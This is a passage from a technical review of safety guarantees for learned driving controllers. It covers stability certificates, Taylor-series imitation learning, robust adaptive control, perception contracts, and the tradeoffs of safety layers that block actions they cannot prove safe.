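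But no network can pass the test as the paper defines it. The test covers every response from the network's hidden units within a certain range, including no response at all, in which case the car doesn't steer. A car that is parallel to its path and 10 centimetres to one side then stays there, so V doesn't shrink and the largest eigenvalue can't be negative. The reported values must come from a different model or an extra assumption that the paper doesn't describe. One common fix is to assume a minimum response from the hidden units, but that assumption usually holds only for small disturbances, so the certificate would apply only near the path.

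Even a sound certificate of this kind would guarantee only stability, not collision avoidance, and only for the speed, weight and tyre grip used in the matrix.

### Learning how the driver would have corrected

The cruise controller and the steering network both avoid the problem of learning recovery from a human. *TaSIL: Taylor Series Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses it by training the policy to match both the expert's action and its derivatives, which describe how the action would change if the car were slightly out of place. In the earlier example of two systems with indistinguishable recordings, the first derivative is the number *a* that the imitator had no way to learn.

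A simplified calculation shows why the derivative matters. Suppose that, with the expert in control, a steering error of size s never pushes the car more than 2s off course. Suppose also that the policy's steering differs from the expert's by at most e on the expert's path, and that this difference grows by at most k for each unit the car is off course. If G is the furthest the car ever gets from the expert's path, then

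G ≤ 2(e + kG), so G ≤ 2e / (1 − 2k) as long as k is below one half

With e at 0.01 and k at 0.1, the car stays within 0.025 however long it drives. If k is above one half, the calculation gives no limit, and errors may compound exponentially. Ordinary cloning makes e small but does not constrain k. Matching the first derivative as well makes both small.

The method requires an expert who recovers from disturbances, and the theorem specifies how robust the expert must be. If small errors have a less than proportional effect on the car's position, plain cloning is enough. Less robust experts require more derivatives. The guarantee is probabilistic. Ignoring constants, (1/ε)^r / δ demonstrations are enough to keep the car within ε of the expert's path with probability at least 1 − δ, where r is smaller for a more robust expert.

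Recordings of human driving don't contain derivatives, because a driver who stays in the centre of the lane never shows how they would steer if the car were 10 centimetres to the left. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest estimating the derivative by asking the expert for actions at nearby positions. This is easy if the expert is a program, but with a person it requires either the same unusual data collection as DAgger or an engineer's guess, like ALVINN's shifted images.

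### How large a shift the adaptive controller covers

TaSIL assumes that the car and its surroundings behave in use as they did in the demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) adds a low-level controller for cases where they behave differently. The controller compares the car's measured motion with a model's prediction and applies a correction to cancel the difference. If a crosswind pushed the car left of its predicted path, for example, the controller would steer right. The total deviation from the expert is then at most the limit from TaSIL plus a limit for the disturbance.

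The size of the shift covered is an input to the proof. At a state x, the unknown push on the system may be as large as

Δ × √(1 + |x|²)

and the developer must know Δ beforehand. Random noise has a similar limit. A larger Δ gives a weaker limit on the car's deviation. The paper's experiment uses an abstract system with four variables, not a car. There the disturbance made TaSIL unstable on its own, and the extra controller kept the deviation bounded. This supports the method, but it gives no value of Δ for rain or worn tyres.

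This kind of robustness also depends on the form of the disturbance. A slightly misaligned wheel fits the model well, because steering can cancel its effect. Ice fits badly, because the model puts no limit on the force the controller can apply, while tyres on ice can apply very little. A town's first roundabout isn't covered, because it isn't a force acting on the car.

The guarantee is again probabilistic, and very low failure probabilities require far more demonstrations. By the stated growth rates, reducing the permitted failure probability from one in 20 to one in 100 million makes the disturbance limit about 38 times as large and the TaSIL limit 5 million times as large. Offsetting the TaSIL increase requires more than 5 million times as many demonstrations. Gahlawat and colleagues also acknowledge that the combined result currently measures deviation from the demonstrations in the training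 set. Extending it to new starting points requires a further condition that TaSIL doesn't ensure.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add safety to this system by penalising the policy for coming too close to a forbidden area. They train it on the worst disturbances within a distance ρ of the expert's path. In simulation, a drone trained this way left its circular route to avoid the forbidden area, while drones trained with the earlier methods flew into it. But safety is again a penalty rather than a constraint, and the researchers chose ρ by experiment. They note that training the policy requires ρ, which itself depends on the learned policy, and leave this problem to future work. The method also assumes that the expert's derivatives are available.

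### What the proofs need from perception

Each of these proofs takes the positions and speeds of things on the road as given, but a real car has only estimates of them, mostly from neural networks. A perception contract is a limit on the error in those estimates under specified conditions. For example, it might require that in daylight the car detects every vehicle up to 150 metres ahead, overestimates its distance by at most 5 per cent and estimates its speed to within 1 metre per second.

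The engineer can then prove that the car is safe for every estimate the contract allows. In the RSS example with both cars at 25 metres per second, the minimum gap was 78 metres. If the car in front could actually be travelling at 24 metres per second, the minimum gap rises to 81 metres. The true distance may also be shorter than the estimate, so the car has to keep a measured gap of 85 metres.

The contract separates the proof from the network, but the evidence that the network meets the contract is still usually statistical. At ten images a second, a network that violates the contract on one image in a million does so every 28 hours on average. Many of these violations would last a tenth of a second and do no harm, but a network that misreads a set of cones may misread them in every image until the car has passed them.

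Violations may also cluster at the worst moments. In the recordings that Acerbo and colleagues used, the radar switched to a nearer vehicle whenever another car cut in, so the calculated speed of the car in front showed an impossible deceleration. The researchers deleted those moments from the training data, but a car on the road would still have to handle them. A contract about speed errors would fail during a cut-in, just when the car needed to decide whether to brake.

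A new sensor requires new evidence that it meets the contract. If the new camera meets the old limits, the proof about driving still holds. If it meets only looser limits, say 10 per cent for distance and 3 metres per second for speed, the measured gap has to grow from 85 metres to 96. A camera mounted 20 centimetres off its expected position is worse, because every estimate of lane position is then wrong by about that much, which violates a contract that allows 10 centimetres of error. The adaptive controller described above wouldn't help, since it relies on the same measurements and would hold the car in the wrong place.

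### Does a gate block too much or admit too much?

A sceptic can object that engineers can prove only some safe actions to be safe. Pulling out of a junction into a small gap in heavy traffic usually works because another driver makes room, but engineers cannot assume this in a worst-case proof. A safety layer that blocks every unproved action would therefore leave the car waiting at the junction. Allowing some of these actions would avoid the wait but give up the guarantee.

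SafetyNet's safety layer made the car overcautious more often and still let collisions through. Geiger and Straehle's layer shows the same tension between safety and freedom of movement. Their car could move freely only because the layer ignored cars behind it, so it in effect allowed actions that weren't proven safe from a rear-end crash. Lin and colleagues tried a stricter braking rule based on full stopping distance. It was safe at all speeds, but they advise against it because the large gaps would cause traffic jams.

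Some of this caution comes from the mathematics and not from the road. SpaceEx accepts only linear formulas, so the stricter rule used a simplified stopping distance of 91 metres at 22 metres per second, when the exact figure is 61. The drone method has a more extreme version of the problem. Its safety margin is

ρ × √(m/δ)

where m is the number of boundaries and δ is the permitted probability of crossing one. With ρ at 1 centimetre and two boundaries, a 5 per cent risk requires a margin of 6 centimetres, but a risk of one in 100 million requires 141 metres. The formula has to allow for every possible shape of the error distribution. Better tools or a justified assumption about that shape could remove much of this margin.

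Another problem with the objection is that a fallback lets the safety layer permit more actions. The layer only has to prove that the car can still reach safety after the next action, not that the network's whole plan is safe. For example, a car can start to edge round a parked van as long as it can stop before meeting oncoming traffic, and the layer checks again a tenth of a second later. This freedom seems to be enough in ordinary car-following, where the verified cruise controller matched human driving about as well with its braking rule as without it.

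A safety layer can still leave a car stuck in a safe place where it makes no progress. In Geiger and Straehle's example, a policy makes a small error, and the only safe action left is to move onto the hard shoulder. If the policy was trained without the layer, its training did not cover the hard shoulder, and the car may stay there indefinitely. They prove that the resulting imitation error can grow with the square of the horizon, but only linearly if the layer is active during training. In their motorway test, the difference between training with and without the layer was small.

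The sceptic is therefore right that, for any fixed set of assumptions, the gate has to block some safe actions or admit some unproved ones. This drawback appears to be small when following a car on a motorway, but it is probably much larger at a crowded junction, where progress depends on other people giving way. If another driver breaks the assumed limits, every available action may be unproved, and no gate can handle that case because the car still has to do something.

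### What has to be proved again

Safety layers are useful to a developer who retrains often. If the proof covers any proposal the network could make, the developer doesn't have to show that the new network is no worse than the old one on the property the layer enforces.

| Method | After a change of road | After a change of sensor | After retraining the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and Straehle's layer | Limits on other road users, and the fallback manoeuvres | Perception contract | Nothing |
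| SafetyNet (tests, no proof) | Tests of the rules and forecasts | Tests of the whole system | Collision tests |
| Lin and colleagues' cruise controller | Speed and braking limits, then the SpaceEx check | Perception contract, which the original proof lacks | Nothing, if the braking rule stays the same |
| Vu and colleagues' steering network | Eigenvalue test, if speed or grip changes | Perception contract | Eigenvalue test for the new network |
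| TaSIL with adaptive control | Δ, and the demonstrations if the expert would drive differently | Perception contract | The limit on imitation error |

Retraining the network doesn't affect the safety proof, but the retrained network may brake or get stuck more often, or rely on the fallback for more of the journey. The developer has to test for these changes.

Other software updates can affect every row. In the RSS example, an update that lengthens the car's response time from 1 second to 1.2 seconds raises the minimum gap from 78 metres to 86. The car would then follow 8 metres too closely, even if the layer's own code were unchanged.
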